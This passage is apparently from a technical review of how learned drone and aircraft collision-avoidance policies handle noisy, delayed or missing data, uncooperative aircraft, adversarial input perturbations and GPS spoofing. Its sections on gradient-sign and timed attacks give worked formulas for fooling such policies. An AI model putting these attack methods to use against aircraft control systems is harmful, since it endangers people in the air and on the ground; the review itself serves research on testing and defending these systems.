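A test that draws a new random error for every report doesn't show how a policy handles persistent errors. The vote over randomised inputs that Guo and colleagues used in unfamiliar sectors doesn't correct these errors, because every copy of the observation contains any error in the original.

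### Late and missing reports

Delay also causes a systematic error, because an old report always places a moving aircraft behind its true position. An ADS-B transmitter compensates by moving the position forward before broadcasting it. *A study of uncompensated latency in ADS-B reports* (2020) measured the remaining delay in live recordings from Chicago. Each tenth of a second of uncorrected delay misplaces an airliner flying at 250 m/s by 25 m, which hardly matters when aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart. The same delay misplaces a 20 m/s drone by only 2 m. For drones, lost messages are a bigger problem than uncorrected delay, because each one makes the latest report a full second older.

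Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Effect of CNS Systems Performance on Autonomous Separation in U-Space*, tested MVP with three kinds of communication. The drones exchanged data every 0.05 seconds in the ideal case and once per second in the second case. The third case added delays, with a 67.5% probability of receiving a message within 3 seconds and 97.5% within 5. The drones flew at 15 to 35 knots, so they could travel 39 to 90 m in 5 seconds.

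With ideal communication, MVP prevented almost every loss of separation unless its look-ahead time was only 6 seconds. Once-per-second updates reduced the success rate, and delays reduced it further. Increasing the look-ahead time to 15 seconds helped considerably, but increasing it to 50 or 100 seconds added little. With a 50 m separation limit, the closest approach across the simulations was about 25 m, while a 30 m limit could lead to a collision.

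Another hand-written method restricts each command so that drones stay outside one another's safety zones. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested this method with 150 drones and delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. In two of three traffic patterns, the success rate fell from about 96% at 1 second to just over 92% at 5 seconds. The failure rate therefore nearly doubled, although the paper calls the decline graceful. Success fell more sharply in the third pattern, where drones fly directly towards each other and have less time to react.

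A receiver can correct an old position by moving it forward along the reported course. This works until the intruder manoeuvres, which it is most likely to do during a conflict. *RVC-NMPC* (2025) simulates delays of up to 0.4 seconds combined with message rates as low as two per second. By the time the data are processed, one of the paper's agile drones can have moved more than 4 m and changed velocity by more than 8 m/s, so a correction that assumes straight flight would miss most of a sharp turn.

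The effect of a lost message on a learned policy depends on the software that prepares the policy's observation. If the software deletes the intruder, the observation is the same as if the intruder did not exist, and a network with attention processes a shorter list. If the software keeps the last position, the intruder appears to stand still although its reported velocity is not zero. The observation could also include the age of each report so that the policy can learn to keep further away from aircraft with old data, but this would work only if it trained with such data.

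One of the two main experiments, by Vlaskin and colleagues, changed the reported positions but not their timing. In the other, the New York reception test, an aircraft received either all traffic data or none, whereas real reception can fail for part of a flight. In their 2025 simulations of MVP, Rahman and colleagues gave each update an 80% chance of arriving. If losses are independent, the chance of losing three consecutive updates is 0.8%, and losing ten in a row is practically impossible. A building that blocks the signal could cause such a loss.

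Policies that handle one of these faults may not handle another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined learned policies that work together and found that those that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy.

For aircraft, the best evidence that training with faults can help is still the urban study by Fremond and colleagues, whose disturbances included lost communications and sensor faults. Vlaskin and colleagues added only position noise and found little benefit. The two studies used different traffic, but their results would be consistent if most of the benefit came from practice with missing or faulty data.

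## Aircraft that do not cooperate or comply

Accurate position data do not show whether another aircraft will help resolve a conflict. *Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) notes that much of the research on conflict resolution assumes cooperation or central enforcement. A policy trained only with copies of itself may rely on other aircraft to manoeuvre too, and it can fail when they hold their course or their pilots respond late, wrongly or not at all.

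### Who supplies the missing distance

The two drones in the earlier example are on course to pass 60 m apart in 25 seconds, 40 m short of a 100 m limit. If they split the 40 m equally, each moves 20 m to its right, at 0.8 m/s. MVP instead has each drone move the full 40 m. The table shows how far apart they pass if the ownship makes its planned change at once and neither drone makes a later correction.

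| What the intruder does | Each drone plans half | Each drone plans all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Responds at once | 100 m | 140 m |
| Responds 15 seconds late | 88 m | 116 m |
| Holds its course | 80 m | 100 m |
| Moves the wrong way | 60 m | 60 m |

Splitting the avoidance manoeuvre between both drones halves the detours, but they lose separation unless both respond on time. If the intruder moves the wrong way, it cancels out the ownship's manoeuvre, whether the plan was to share the avoidance or leave it all to the ownship.

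A resolver that recalculates can make up for some of this. In *Evaluating Interoperability of Deconfliction Algorithms in UAS Traffic Management*, Bilgin, Verdoucq and colleagues (2025) ran two methods in the same airspace, one of which was Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a hand-written method. At each step, ORCA calculates the velocity change that would end the conflict and assigns half of it to each drone. If the intruder holds its course, the ownship makes up half of the remaining shortfall at each step, reducing it from 40 m to 20, 10 and then 5 m.

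A learned policy has no explicit rule for how much of the avoidance maneuver each drone should make. Its reward depends on the outcome, so any division that works between two copies of the network can score well, including one in which a drone waits for the other to move. If the other drone never moves, the waiting drone has to move sideways faster to avoid it. To gain another 20 m of separation, it needs an extra 1 m/s of sideways speed when 20 seconds remain, but 4 m/s when 5 seconds remain.

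Training with identical partners doesn't always produce this failure. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trained a network in encounters where both agents followed the same strategy. In one illustrated test, the other agent travelled in a straight line and ignored the conflict. The learned agent veered further to its left than it had with a cooperative partner, and avoided the collision. A policy that observes its partner's motion can respond when the partner doesn't help, but one encounter is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

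Researchers can also make the other aircraft in training less dependable. Li and colleagues had the intruders choose manoeuvres at random, with better-scored ones more likely, so the network could not count on them to respond in the best way.

### Fleets with different software

Sharifi and colleagues measured how well drones from two companies keep apart when each company trains its own policy and keeps it private. Each company flies ten drones over the Dallas suburb. The four routes, each about 10 km long, meet at two merges and one intersection, and the drones can change only their speed.

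In some tests the companies fly identical drones. In others, company B's drones are slower, accelerate less and detect traffic at 750 m instead of 1,000 m. The study compared the learned policies with a hand-written rule that accounts for traffic on merging and crossing routes. The table gives the average number of NMACs per episode, defined here as approaches within 100 m.

| Drones | Company A | Company B | NMACs within a company | NMACs between companies |
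|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Rule | Rule | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Identical | Learned | Learned | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Identical | Learned | Rule | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Different | Rule | Rule | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Different | Learned | Learned | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Different | Learned | Rule | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Most of the NMACs that remained between learned policies involved drones from different companies. The layout explains part of this, because both merges join a route of company A to a route of company B. The rule-based fleets flew the same layout, so they are a baseline. With identical drones, replacing both rules with learned policies cut NMACs between drones of the same company, which shared a network, by 83%, but cut those between companies by only 13%. With different drones, the reductions were 90% and 40%.

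A learned policy did better with a rule-based partner than with another learned one. The rule stayed fixed during training, so the network could learn what to expect from it, whereas two networks that train together both keep changing. The learned fleet also seems to have done more of the waiting. When both fleets flew identical drones, its flights averaged 5.46 minutes, compared with 5.02 for the rule-based fleet.

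These partners were different, but each policy had trained alongside the one it met in the test, and the rule also reacted to traffic. Sharifi and colleagues trained each combination from five random starting points, so company A's policy from one run could be tested with company B's from another. That would show how much of the performance depends on having trained together.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), from the same research group, put ten drones controlled by a language model among 15 to 20 rule-based drones. In one of three layouts, drones controlled by a model tuned with reinforcement learning had fewer NMACs with each other than drones controlled by a model trained on labelled examples (0.6 per episode against 0.8), but more with rule-based drones (1.7 against 1.1).

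The paper describes this as a trade-off between coordination and robustness. The figures come from only ten episodes, so the first difference amounts to two NMACs. Training also rewarded the model for matching the hand-written rule's answer to single traffic situations, not for flying with partners, so the model could not learn a division of labour.

Hand-written methods can also conflict with each other. Bilgin and colleagues combined ORCA, which makes small corrections, with PGFlow, which treats traffic like a flowing fluid and always steers drones to the right. The drones flew in two dimensions at 1 to 5 m/s, with full access to each other's positions and velocities. The table gives the risk ratio from 1,000 trials at each fleet size. A ratio of 1 means that NMACs (approaches within 15 m) were as frequent as with no avoidance.

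| Drones | ORCA only | PGFlow only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The mixture was less safe than either method alone at every fleet size, although the paper's abstract calls the performance comparable. The gap narrows with 16 drones, but the share of possible pairs that run different methods also falls, from 67% with four drones to 53% with 16. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, and drones with the same method do as well as in the single-method trials, an encounter between drones using different methods was about twice as likely to end in an NMAC as one between drones using the same method, at all three fleet sizes. Two methods that each work well can therefore interfere with each other even when neither has learned to rely on a partner.

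### A ground service with partial control

The ground-based service that Fremond and colleagues simulated in 2026 also has to handle aircraft that do not take part. It runs the same transformer policy separately for each aircraft it controls. When non-cooperative aircraft are present, the service can make only some of the decisions that determine whether two aircraft stay apart. The simulated data faults also reduce the information available to the service.

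A refused instruction and an undetected aircraft therefore cause different problems. Suppose the service tells each of the two drones to move 20 m, and the intruder refuses. If the service recognises the refusal after 10 seconds, it has 15 seconds to move the ownship another 20 m, which takes an extra 1.3 m/s. If the service never detects the intruder, it sends no instructions and the drones pass 60 m apart. Training on refusals cannot help a policy in that case, because its observation does not contain the other drone. The service needs another source of data, such as radar.

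Without an acknowledgement, the service cannot tell whether an aircraft that does not follow an instruction has refused it or never received it.

Training with several of these faults cut critical safety violations by about two-thirds in non-cooperative traffic, so learning from poor information also helped when the service lacked control. Uncertain positions may have trained the policy to leave wider margins, which help whether or not the other aircraft cooperates. Alternatively, the communication losses may have included lost instructions. An aircraft that misses an instruction behaves like one that ignores it, so the policy would then have been trained with unresponsive aircraft. Testing each trained variant with accurate data among non-cooperative aircraft could separate these explanations.

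The reduction is relative, so its practical value depends on how often the solver trained in ideal conditions failed. If that solver had 30 critical violations in 1,000 flights, the reduction would leave about ten.

A non-cooperative intruder with a fixed intent does not help resolve the conflict, but it does not undo the ownship's manoeuvre either. For example, if the ownship moves 40 m and the intruder holds its course, they pass 100 m apart as planned. If the intruder instead changes course with 10 seconds left and drifts towards the ownship at 3 m/s, they pass 70 m apart. This could help explain why the improved solver handled fixed intentions well but changing ones somewhat less well.

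### Drones among crewed aircraft

Crewed aircraft fly much faster than drones and require more separation, which helps to explain why Fremond and colleagues found mixing the two hazardous at short look-ahead times. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 1.2 km in 60 seconds. That may be enough to stay a few hundred metres from a light aircraft, but the drone would need almost eight minutes to cover the 5 nautical miles that airliners keep from each other. If the airliner does not give way, a solver that detects the conflict a minute or two ahead cannot restore that distance by moving only the drone.

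*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026), a study from Dresden, trained a drone to do all the avoiding itself. The other aircraft fly under visual flight rules (VFR), which make pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding traffic, but in the simulation they behave partly at random. The policy, trained with PPO, receives their position, distance and heading, as well as risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres. Its reward heavily penalises losses of separation and time spent in a risk zone.

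The simulation models the drone's attitude and three-dimensional motion, and treats each crewed aircraft as a point with realistic speed limits. The researchers report consistent, collision-free flights, including after sudden intrusions. The policy was never trained with aircraft that reliably cooperated, so nothing in its training rewarded waiting for cooperation.

Random behaviour is only a rough model of a pilot. A pilot who sees the drone may turn to avoid it at the same moment that the drone turns, and a pilot who has not seen it may circle over one place for several minutes. Avoiding collisions is also a weaker standard than keeping the minimum distance, and it takes many test encounters to show that failures are rare. *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a drone avoided three randomly placed intruders in all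 500 test scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

### Pilots who do not follow advisories

Airline pilots already receive automated avoidance instructions from TCAS, and radar recordings show how they respond. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, explain that TCAS times its advisories for a pilot who reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity. If TCAS tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute 25 seconds before the closest point of approach, a pilot who responds as assumed gains about 460 feet by then. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to react gains about 335 feet.

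Pilots often do not follow advisories. Londner and Moss cite a US radar study that found 41% compliance with climb advisories and 59% with descend advisories. At those rates, if one pilot is told to climb and the other to descend, and they decide independently, both comply in 24% of encounters, only one does in 52%, and neither does in 24%. A resolver that needs both aircraft to comply would therefore lack that cooperation in about three-quarters of encounters.

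European estimates of pilot compliance vary with the method and the type of advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar data from core European airspace and concluded that pilots often fly advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that in the EUROCONTROL analysis, correct responses to climb and descend advisories never exceeded 30%, and up to 22% of responses were in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, reports 38% correct responses and 34% opposite responses for advisories overall.

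Pilots report much better compliance than the radar analysis found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, pilots said they did not follow 15% of advisories and moved the opposite way in 6%. The radar analysis requires a particular vertical speed, so it counts a weak response as incorrect, but a pilot may not remember one as a failure to comply.

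Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot could see the other aircraft (45% of cases). The European radar study did not examine pilots' reasons, according to *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

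A single average compliance rate would still be a poor model of a pilot. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters, counting a pilot as compliant if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Five factors determined the probability of compliance in their model:

- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's present climb or descent;
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways;
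- whether the advisory was to climb or descend;
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft;
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

Simulations of dangerous encounters using this model showed that standard pilot models may underestimate the collision risk. A simulator in which pilots ignore a random 40% of instructions has the same weakness, because it spreads the refusals evenly over easy and difficult encounters.

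TCAS is a last resort, and its advisories are mandatory in most circumstances, so these percentages may not apply to a tactical resolver's earlier and less urgent instructions. They do show that crews do not always fly the manoeuvres they are sent. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow advisories correctly, which should reduce late and weak responses.

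Pilots are also sometimes right to refuse an instruction. They must follow an onboard avoidance instruction immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator. If a ground-based resolver instructs an aircraft to descend while TCAS, the onboard system, instructs it to climb, the pilot has to climb. A resolver that continues to plan around the descent would then move other traffic to fit a manoeuvre that the pilot must refuse.

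## Small deliberate changes to a policy's inputs

Sensor noise, lost messages and unhelpful pilots can all defeat a policy without anyone intending it, but an attacker could look for the error that does the most damage. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) defines an adversarial perturbation as a small change to an ordinary input that makes a trained network give a wrong output. The change usually has to be small enough to escape detection. For example, moving an intruder's reported position by a few metres makes little physical difference but might change the manoeuvre a conflict resolver chooses. Researchers stress-test networks by applying such changes to simulated observations.

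### The gradient-sign formula

The simplest way to find such a change is the fast gradient sign method, which requires access to the network's weights:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, a))

Here x is the observation and a is the action the policy prefers. J is a loss that is small when the policy strongly prefers a and grows as that preference weakens. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which J changes with each input, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Each input therefore moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that weakens the preference.

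Suppose a drone's policy has two inputs. The first, x₁, is how close an intruder is, from 0 at 1,000 m to 1 at zero distance. The second, x₂, is the predicted miss distance in kilometres. The drone turns away if the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ is above zero, and otherwise holds its course. An intruder 500 m away that will pass at 360 m gives a score of 1.50 − 1.44 = 0.06, so the drone turns.

Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ lowers the score. With ε = 0.01, which is 10 m for either input, the attacker changes x₁ to 0.49 and x₂ to 0.37. The score becomes 1.47 − 1.48 = −0.01, and the drone holds its course. Neither change alone would cancel the turn. Random errors of up to 10 m in each input would cancel it in about 1% of readings, because both errors would have to be near their limits and in the harmful direction.

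The difference between the effects of deliberate and random changes grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a policy has 20 inputs, each with the same weight w. If all of them move by ε in the harmful direction, the score changes by 20wε. If each moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by √20 × wε, or about 4.5wε. All 20 would move in the harmful direction by chance about once in a million readings.

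Over a small enough range, a neural network behaves almost linearly, with the gradient in place of the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger method that takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and keeping the total change to each input within ε.

The two-input policy is easiest to fool when its two options are almost equally good, as they were in this example. The smallest ε that reverses its decision is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.06 / 7 ≈ 0.009. If the predicted miss distance were 125 m, the score would be 1, and ε would have to be at least 0.14, or about 140 m. With a neural network, a small change may reverse the decision even when the right choice is obvious, because the network's output can still change steeply there.

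*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) also applies the formula to one input at a time to measure how much each input affects the expected reward. For an aircraft, ranking the inputs this way could show which data most need protection.

### An aircraft policy with separate safety and goal networks

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked a policy that flies one aircraft across a two-dimensional airspace to a random destination. They describe their work as the first study of adversarial attacks on a learned air traffic controller. The airspace contains 3 to 25 routes, each with one aircraft that holds its heading and speed. At each step, the policy chooses whether to turn left, turn right or go straight, and whether to speed up, slow down or keep the same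 speed, for a total of nine possible actions.

The policy has 20 inputs. Twelve give the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft. The other eight give the ownship's position, velocity, speed and heading, and the position of its destination.

The policy consists of two deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward after each action. The goal network learns from a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.0001 per step. The safety network learns from penalties of 1 for a collision, the paper's term for an NMAC, and 0.5 for a loss of separation. The policy discards every action whose safety value is below the average for all nine actions, then picks the remaining action with the highest combined value.

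This design worked well without an attack. The table gives results for 500 test cases with ten routes. The policies trained with a fixed number of routes receive data on all the other aircraft, while those trained with a varying number receive data on only the nearest three.

| Policy | Routes in training | Flights ending in a collision | Average steps to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Fixed number | 15.0% | 203 |
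| One network | Varying number | 11.8% | 217 |
| Safety and goal networks | Fixed number | 11.8% | 325 |
| Safety and goal networks | Varying number | 2.0% | 316 |

The simulated attacker knows the weights of both networks and can change every input by up to ε. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.03 to study the timing of attacks. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, that is 3% of each input's range. In an airspace 50 km wide, it would shift an aircraft's apparent position by 1.5 km, so a numerically small change can represent a large distance.

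An attack that used the safety network's gradient raised the rates of collisions and losses of separation but barely affected flight time. An attack that used the goal network's gradient made flights longer and caused more collisions. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to the extra time in the air. Another possible cause is that both networks receive the altered observation, so a change computed from one network's gradient can also affect the other's output.

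They also tested an attacker who alters the observation only at some steps. At each step, the attacker converts the values of the nine actions into probabilities, subtracts the smallest from the largest, and attacks only if the difference exceeds a threshold. The difference is 0 when all nine actions are equally safe, in which case changing the decision would achieve little. It is about 0.16 when one action has a safety value of 0 and the other eight have −1. Attacking about 25% of steps in this way raised the collision rate as much as attacking every step.

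The study tests no defence against these attacks. The safety network rules out dangerous actions, but it works from the same altered observation, so the attacks can affect it too. The policy that was safest in normal conditions was most affected by well-timed attacks, while the other three changed little as attacks became more frequent. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker can use that policy's accurate safety values to tell when a wrong action would do the most harm. The comparison is uneven because the single-network policies have no separate safety values, so the attacks on them used the combined values.

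Wang and colleagues recommend designing controllers whose decisions people can understand but whose internal structure stays hidden. Hiding the structure would make the gradient harder to obtain, but it would not make the policy less sensitive to its inputs.

### When a changed action leads to a collision

Wang and colleagues report collision rates but not how often an attack changed the chosen action. The two rates can differ greatly, because a resolver makes many decisions during one encounter and later ones can correct an earlier mistake.

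In the earlier example, a drone has to move 40 m to the right within 25 seconds, which takes a sideways speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose an attack reverses one decision, so the drone moves left at that speed for one second. It then has to move 41.6 m in 24 seconds, which takes 1.7 m/s. If the attack lasts 20 seconds, the drone has to move 72 m in the remaining 5 seconds, which takes 14.4 m/s. At an airspeed of 20 m/s, it would have to turn about 46° almost instantly.

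Changing a single action 25 seconds before the closest point of approach is nearly harmless if the next observation is accurate, but changing a few actions just before that point can be enough to cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A long attack is dangerous even if it starts early, because the later decisions that should correct the mistake also use false data.

Experiments with simulated cars show that a few changes may be enough to cause a collision when there is little time to recover. *Less is More* (2024) tested a method that chooses when to attack a driving policy. Against a policy trained with PPO, the method raised the collision rate from 10% to 96% with an average of about 2.5 attacks per episode. Another method needed about 17 attacks per episode to reach 98%.

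Attacks on the aircraft policy in the 2022 study had to alter its inputs at far more steps than attacks on the driving policy did. They altered a quarter of the steps, which is 79 in a 316-step flight, although collisions would have cut some attacked flights short. The simulations differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if an aircraft usually has more time to correct a bad decision than a car in traffic.

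A stress test should report the number of changed actions, the number of collisions, and the time left before the closest point of approach when each action changed. Many of the changes are between two safe manoeuvres, so counting changed actions alone would exaggerate the danger. If the test counted only collisions, it could miss a policy that often chooses badly and recovers only because the simulated traffic is light.

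### Drones that switch between robust policies

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) tested a defence for a drone that flies past moving obstacles, which could be other drones on fixed paths. The drone receives the relative positions of its destination and the nearest obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity. A hand-written planner guides it around obstacles much as water flows around a rock. The learned policy sets three of the planner's parameters, including how strongly an obstacle pushes the path away.

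The drone can use any of five policies. One is a nominal policy. The other four trained with an adversary, a second network that supplies part of each action and tries to lower the reward. If the adversary's share is α, the drone carries out:

action = (1 − α) × policy's choice + α × adversary's choice

Panda and Guo trained the four policies with α at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They rejected a fifth, with α at 0.5, because its rewards after training did not differ significantly from those during its early random exploration. Training disturbed the four policies' actions, whereas the later attacks falsified their observations.

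Discounted Thompson sampling chooses among the five policies. It counts each policy's successes and failures, uses those counts to draw a random estimate of its success rate, and selects the policy with the highest estimate. It usually selects a policy with a good record, but still occasionally tries one with few results. Older results lose a fifth of their weight at every step, so the choice can change if the attack changes. After ten steps, a result has 11% of its original weight.

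Panda and Guo simulate attacks on the nominal policy and measure how far the attacks shift each policy's estimates of future reward from the nominal policy's normal ones. They base success and failure on this shift, not on whether the drone avoided anything, and a smaller shift gives a higher probability of success. Across attack strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, the policy with α at 0.3 usually had the smallest shift, but at a strength of 1.0 the policy with α at 0.2 had a smaller one. This variation is their main reason for switching between policies instead of relying on one.

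The attack strengths are measured in standard deviations of each input, so these changes are not small. If an input follows a bell curve, a change of 2.5 standard deviations can move an average reading to a value that only about 1 in 160 ordinary readings would exceed. Such an attack tests whether a policy can cope with badly wrong data, some of which a simple range check might detect.

In the main comparison, the researchers attacked the drone with PGD in an airspace with several obstacles, although the policies had trained with only one. They report that switching raised the average reward by 50%. Switching also produced about 5% more conflict-free flights than adversarial training and about 10% more than an existing robust method in which an adversary sometimes takes over the action.

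The safety gain is much less certain than the gain in reward. The tests covered 100 episodes, and if about 80 were conflict-free, two equally good methods would often differ by five or six episodes by chance. Adversarial training also gave a more consistent number of conflicts, but less efficient routes. Because the reward includes progress towards the destination, much of the 50% gain in reward may come from shorter routes. Testing the policy with α at 0.3 on its own would show how much of the benefit comes from switching, especially at attack strengths of 2.0 and 2.5, where that policy already had the smallest shift.

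Panda and Guo call their method antifragile, meaning that it improves under attack. Their proof assumes that the attack changes slowly enough for the sampler to learn which policy suits it. The expected reward can rise while the sampler learns, but it can't exceed that of the best of the five fixed policies. The proof does not show that a drone flies better under attack than when it is not attacked.

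A defence against one disturbance may not help against another. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested policies with a constant position error that none had trained with, and the nominal policy outperformed several robust ones. The best existing robust method reached its destination within 500 steps in about 20–24% of flights. A new method, which trains against gradually stronger perturbations, did so in 99–100%. These figures don't measure whether the aircraft avoided collisions.

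*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that training against attacks can also make deep Q-learning, the kind of training that Wang and colleagues used, fail to learn a game at all. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) presents checking a policy's behaviour during flight as a complement to robust training or a substitute for it.

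### How realistic the attacker's access is

The attacker in the 2022 study knows every weight and every true input, and can change all 20 inputs at once just before the policy acts. In service, the 12 inputs that describe other aircraft would probably come from radio broadcasts. The other eight describe the ownship and its destination, so an attacker would need access to the ownship's systems to change them freely. An attacker with that access might be able to command the aircraft directly and would have little need for a subtle perturbation.

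The changes also have to be consistent with each other. The observation gives the ownship's velocity both as two components and as a speed and heading. The formula alters these four numbers separately, so they would often contradict each other, which a simple check could detect. Physical disturbances are more constrained. False satellite signals, for example, shift the ownship's position as a whole and cannot move each input in its own worst direction.

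Panda and Guo assume an attacker with less access, who does not have the drone's policy and works from an approximate copy inferred from its behaviour. They do not build such a copy in their experiments, and they treat their simulated perturbations as an abstraction of the threat. The results therefore don't show how much an inaccurate copy weakens an attack. They also don't show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew about the switching and looked for changes that mislead all five policies.

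These limits suggest that real attacks would often do less damage than the simulated ones. But a gradient-based test follows the slope of the network from one starting point, so it may miss a more harmful change nearby. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* uses the gradient-sign method because it takes less computation than stronger attacks, so passing that test is weak evidence of safety.

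Harmful combinations of errors can also arise without an attacker. If 1,000 drones each make one decision per second, the fleet makes 3.6 million decisions an hour. If each decision used 20 inputs with independent random errors of equal size, all 20 errors would point in the harmful direction three or four times an hour. Later reports would correct most of these, but a test on a few hundred random flights would be unlikely to include such a combination at a moment when it mattered. Formal verification can search a whole range of inputs instead of sampling it, and researchers have used it to find adversarial inputs for the ACAS Xu networks.

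## A drone separation policy given false satellite positions

An attacker can falsify an aircraft's position without access to its software, because satellite receivers depend on weak radio signals. A transmitter on the ground can drown out those signals (jamming) or imitate them so that the receiver computes a false position (spoofing). Two linked studies from George Washington University simulated how false positions affect a learned policy for delivery drones. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (March 2026), Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues trained a policy to withstand false positions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (July 2026), Zongo and Wei left a trained policy unchanged and added a safeguard that runs during flight.

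### How common interference is

The best figures on GPS loss come from airliners. According to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), aircraft in the airline association's data programme lost their GPS signal 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 times in 2025. From August 2021 to December 2025, the programme recorded about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights.

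Crews usually notice jamming at once, because their systems stop receiving a signal. Spoofing is harder to detect and sometimes triggers no warning in the cockpit. Airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to IATA (2026). More diligent reporting could account for part of the increase.

Interference is heaviest near conflict zones. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported nearly 123,000 disrupted flights from January to April 2025 (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, 2025). In April, interference affected more than 27% of the region's flights. Thirteen EU member states asked the European Commission for immediate action that June, and EASA and EUROCONTROL published the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* in February 2026. EASA also publishes a list of affected regions,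 which it updates weekly.

Spoofing has occurred in the United States, far from any war. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the US congressional watchdog, describes spoofing around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures. The FAA still has no tools to detect spoofing as it happens, so it can investigate only after someone reports a problem.

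None of these figures is a rate for drones over a city, but drones have fewer backups for GPS. Controllers can check an airliner's position by radar, but a small drone's neighbours have only the GPS position it broadcasts. One false signal can therefore corrupt both the drone's own position and every nearby drone's picture of the traffic. Buildings can have a similar effect without an attacker, because they reflect signals and cause position errors of 10 to 60 m in city streets.

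### The false observation with the lowest value

Zongo and colleagues simulated Amazon MK30 delivery drones in BlueSky. The drones fly two routes, each about 10 km long, that cross once and later merge. They enter each route at random intervals of at least 30 seconds and cruise at 20 m/s. Every second, the policy raises or lowers a drone's speed by 5 knots, or holds it, keeping it between 7.5 and 36 m/s. In the simulation, an NMAC is an approach within 100 m.

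The observation has six rows of six numbers, one row for the ownship and one for each of up to five intruders within 500 m. At each step, the policy receives a false observation with probability R and an accurate one otherwise. In a false observation, each aircraft's position can be off by up to 60 m on each of two axes, its speed by up to 2 m/s and its heading by up to 5°. An error of 60 m on both axes puts an aircraft 85 m from its true position, so errors in opposite directions for the ownship and an intruder can change the apparent gap between them by 170 m, much more than the NMAC threshold.

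The attack uses a second output of the network, the value V, which estimates the total future reward from a given traffic situation. All the rewards in this study are penalties or zero, so a lower value means more expected danger. The attack looks for the false observation with the lowest value. Let s be the true observation, δᵢ the change to input i, and κᵢ the largest change allowed. For small changes, V is nearly linear:

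V(s + δ) ≈ V(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which V changes with input i. Each term contains only one of the changes, so the attack can minimise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ = −κᵢ. If gᵢ is negative, it is lowest when δᵢ = +κᵢ. In both cases:

δᵢ = −κᵢ · sign(gᵢ)

lowest V ≈ V(s) − (κ₁|g₁| + κ₂|g₂| + … + κₙ|gₙ|)

Suppose the estimated value is −0.30, and that it rises by 0.002 for every extra metre between the ownship and an intruder and falls by 0.01 for every metre per second added to the intruder's speed. If the attack makes the intruder appear 60 m closer and 2 m/s faster, the estimated value falls to −0.30 − 0.12 − 0.02 = −0.44.

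This is the gradient-sign method, using the estimated value instead of the loss and a separate limit for each input. It needs only one gradient calculation per observation, so training doesn't require a second network that learns to attack.

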